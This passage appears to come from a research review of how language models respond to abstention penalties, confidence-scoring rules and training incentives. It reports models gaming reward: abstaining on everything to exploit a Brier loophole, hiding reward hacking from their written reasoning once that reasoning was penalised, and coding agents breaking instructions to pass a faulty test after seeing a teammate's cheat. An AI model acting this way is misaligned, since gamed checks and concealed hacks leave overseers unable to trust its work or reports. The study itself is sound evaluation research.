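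Abstention could not rise much from 93%, but this does not explain the result in the first row. Nor does it explain why abstention rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models, which had rates between 38% and 66%. Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added line, the average model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's confidence.

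When the prompt permitted abstention without mentioning any threshold, the models abstained 55% of the time, compared with 20% under the full rule at t = 0.75. They seem to have responded to whether and how the prompt offered abstention, and hardly at all to the stated penalty.

Moon tested whether the models could apply the rule at all by telling them how likely an answer was to be correct and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04 when they also saw the question and their own answer, and 0.18 when they saw only the numbers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question present, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on their own answers by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. So even a model that can partly apply the rule to a stated probability may not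 apply it when it has to judge its own answer.

A good score at a single threshold can also mislead. OLMo 2 32B scored well above zero at t = 0.75, where all 12 smaller models would have done better by always abstaining. But its abstention rate was 40% at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9, so it was not adjusting to the penalty. Similarly, an agent in the reporting game can have low regret without responding to Π.

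Larger models tend to respond more to incentives, though not accurately. Moon describes a 2026 case study in which Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that frontier models refused more questions as the penalty grew. The models came closer to the best choices when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score, which suggests that part of the failure lies in combining these steps.

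In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues measured how models weigh their own confidence against a stated threshold for answering. Gemma 27B abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its confidence too little weight. A ten-point rise in confidence offset only about a 6.6-point rise in the threshold. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should have declined only those it was almost sure to get wrong.

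These results show why a stated-penalty test needs to repeat the same questions at several thresholds, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The experimenter should report how often the model abstains, how its decisions change with t, and which questions it answers. Repeating the test with different wording would show whether the model is responding to the penalty or to a particular phrase.

### Training models to report their confidence

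If the problem is that a model's estimates of its own accuracy are poor, the designer can reward it for reporting its confidence honestly. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. This is a form of incentive compatibility in which the private information is the forecaster's belief.

The Brier score is a common example. If a model states confidence s, it loses (1 − s)² when its answer is right and s² when it is wrong. If the model assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right, its expected loss is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

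This guarantee applies to a fixed answer, but a language model also chooses its answer. A model that honestly reports its confidence p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and zero at p = 0. If the grader counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the model can get a perfect score by declining every question and stating a confidence of zero. Such a model would be useless even though it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

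Something like this may explain a result in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). The original Qwen3 4B model abstained on 3% of mathematics problems. It abstained on 99% after training with the Brier score and on almost 100% after training with log loss, another proper scoring rule. Two modified rewards brought abstention below 1%.

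Adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer is a simple way to remove the loophole. The bonus does not depend on the stated confidence, so reporting confidence honestly is still optimal, but the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². Answering at p = 0.7 now earns 0.49 on average, while declining earns nothing. The designer can find this kind of loophole before training by calculating the best combination of answer and stated confidence, instead of checking the confidence alone.

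A model's confidence may also be accurate on average but reveal little about which answers are right. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with three seeds to state more accurate confidence, and two of the resulting models gave 29% confidence for about 99% of answers. They had lower Brier losses than the original model, which was almost always highly confident, but their stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter should therefore check both that the model's average confidence is accurate and that it is more confident when it is right.

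#### New tasks and new thresholds

Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Moon tested this with a rule applied outside the model. The model estimated the chance that its answer was correct, a separate step corrected this estimate using questions with known answers, and a program gave the answer only if the corrected estimate exceeded the threshold t. When the questions used for the correction came from the same mix as the test questions, the program answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the test questions at t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Raising t can't increase the share answered, because the program enforces the threshold.

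When Moon corrected the program's confidence estimates using one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied the correction to another, PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had always abstained. When the correction went from PopQA to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still did well at t = 0.5. Moon did not train these models with a scoring rule, so the result is only indirect evidence about such training, but it shows that confidence that is accurate on one kind of factual question can be inaccurate on a very similar kind. A designer who trains with a scoring rule should test calibration on tasks left out of training, and expect both overconfidence and excessive caution.

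The claim that a model adapts to a new penalty through retraining is separate from the claim that a frozen policy adapts to it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the abstention reward during training shifts the balance between accuracy and false answers. A designer who can retrain for each penalty may need nothing more. But Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which a single model that read the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties.

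Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 7B the rule directly, with examples at thresholds t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 that showed which questions to answer. The trained model should have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, because the lower threshold is less demanding, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. Training another model at four thresholds largely corrected the order, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

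But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, this second model answered 93% of questions at t = 0.75, even though the sentence changes neither the penalty nor the model's knowledge. A frozen-policy test with one fixed prompt would have missed this, and the experimenter might have concluded that the model responds to the threshold much more reliably than it does.

### Penalties on written reasoning

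Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can mislead readers about whether an incentive has worked. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one such case that Google found, in a training run where the company mistakenly applied an anti-shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small training run, separate from any production model, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

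If the number of hacks had risen by the same 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An experimenter who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though hacking had become more common and harder to detect.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it rests on a comparison between two runs.

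The model responded to the incentive that Google had actually created. In the reporting game, this would be like fining an agent for writing "I will misreport" while leaving the penalty for misreporting unchanged. The agent can avoid the fine by omitting the sentence, and its margin for honesty stays the same. As with the honesty score in the energy auction, a measure that also determines the penalty is poor evidence of anything else, so the experimenter should judge the solutions by a test that isn't used in training.

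### When agents see a rejected cheat

A designer might also expect a visible rejection to discourage other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Among agents built on gpt-5.6-luna, 7% broke this rule when working alone, and 94% did when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

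Rejection reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats (34%) still went on to cheat. This is far below the rate after an accepted cheat but well above the rate for agents working alone.

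If agents had been weighing the chance of acceptance, near-certain rejection should have made cheating unattractive. Vaid considers two reasons why a cheat might spread, and only the second applies to a rejected cheat. The first is that acceptance works as permission. With no example in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. The second is that the cheat shows agents how to pass a test that honest code fails. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

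These agents all had fixed weights, so their behaviour changed only because of what they read. The response also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so an experimenter who tested only that model would have found no contagion. Testing only gpt-5.6-luna, which did copy cheats, might have led them to assume that every model copies.

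To test whether agents copy the method from a teammate's rejected code, the experimenter could tell some agents that the reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat but not show them the code. If these agents cheat about as rarely as agents working alone, the designer could reduce copying by hiding rejected code from teammates. If they still cheat about a third of the time, knowing that a teammate tried it may be enough to prompt cheating.
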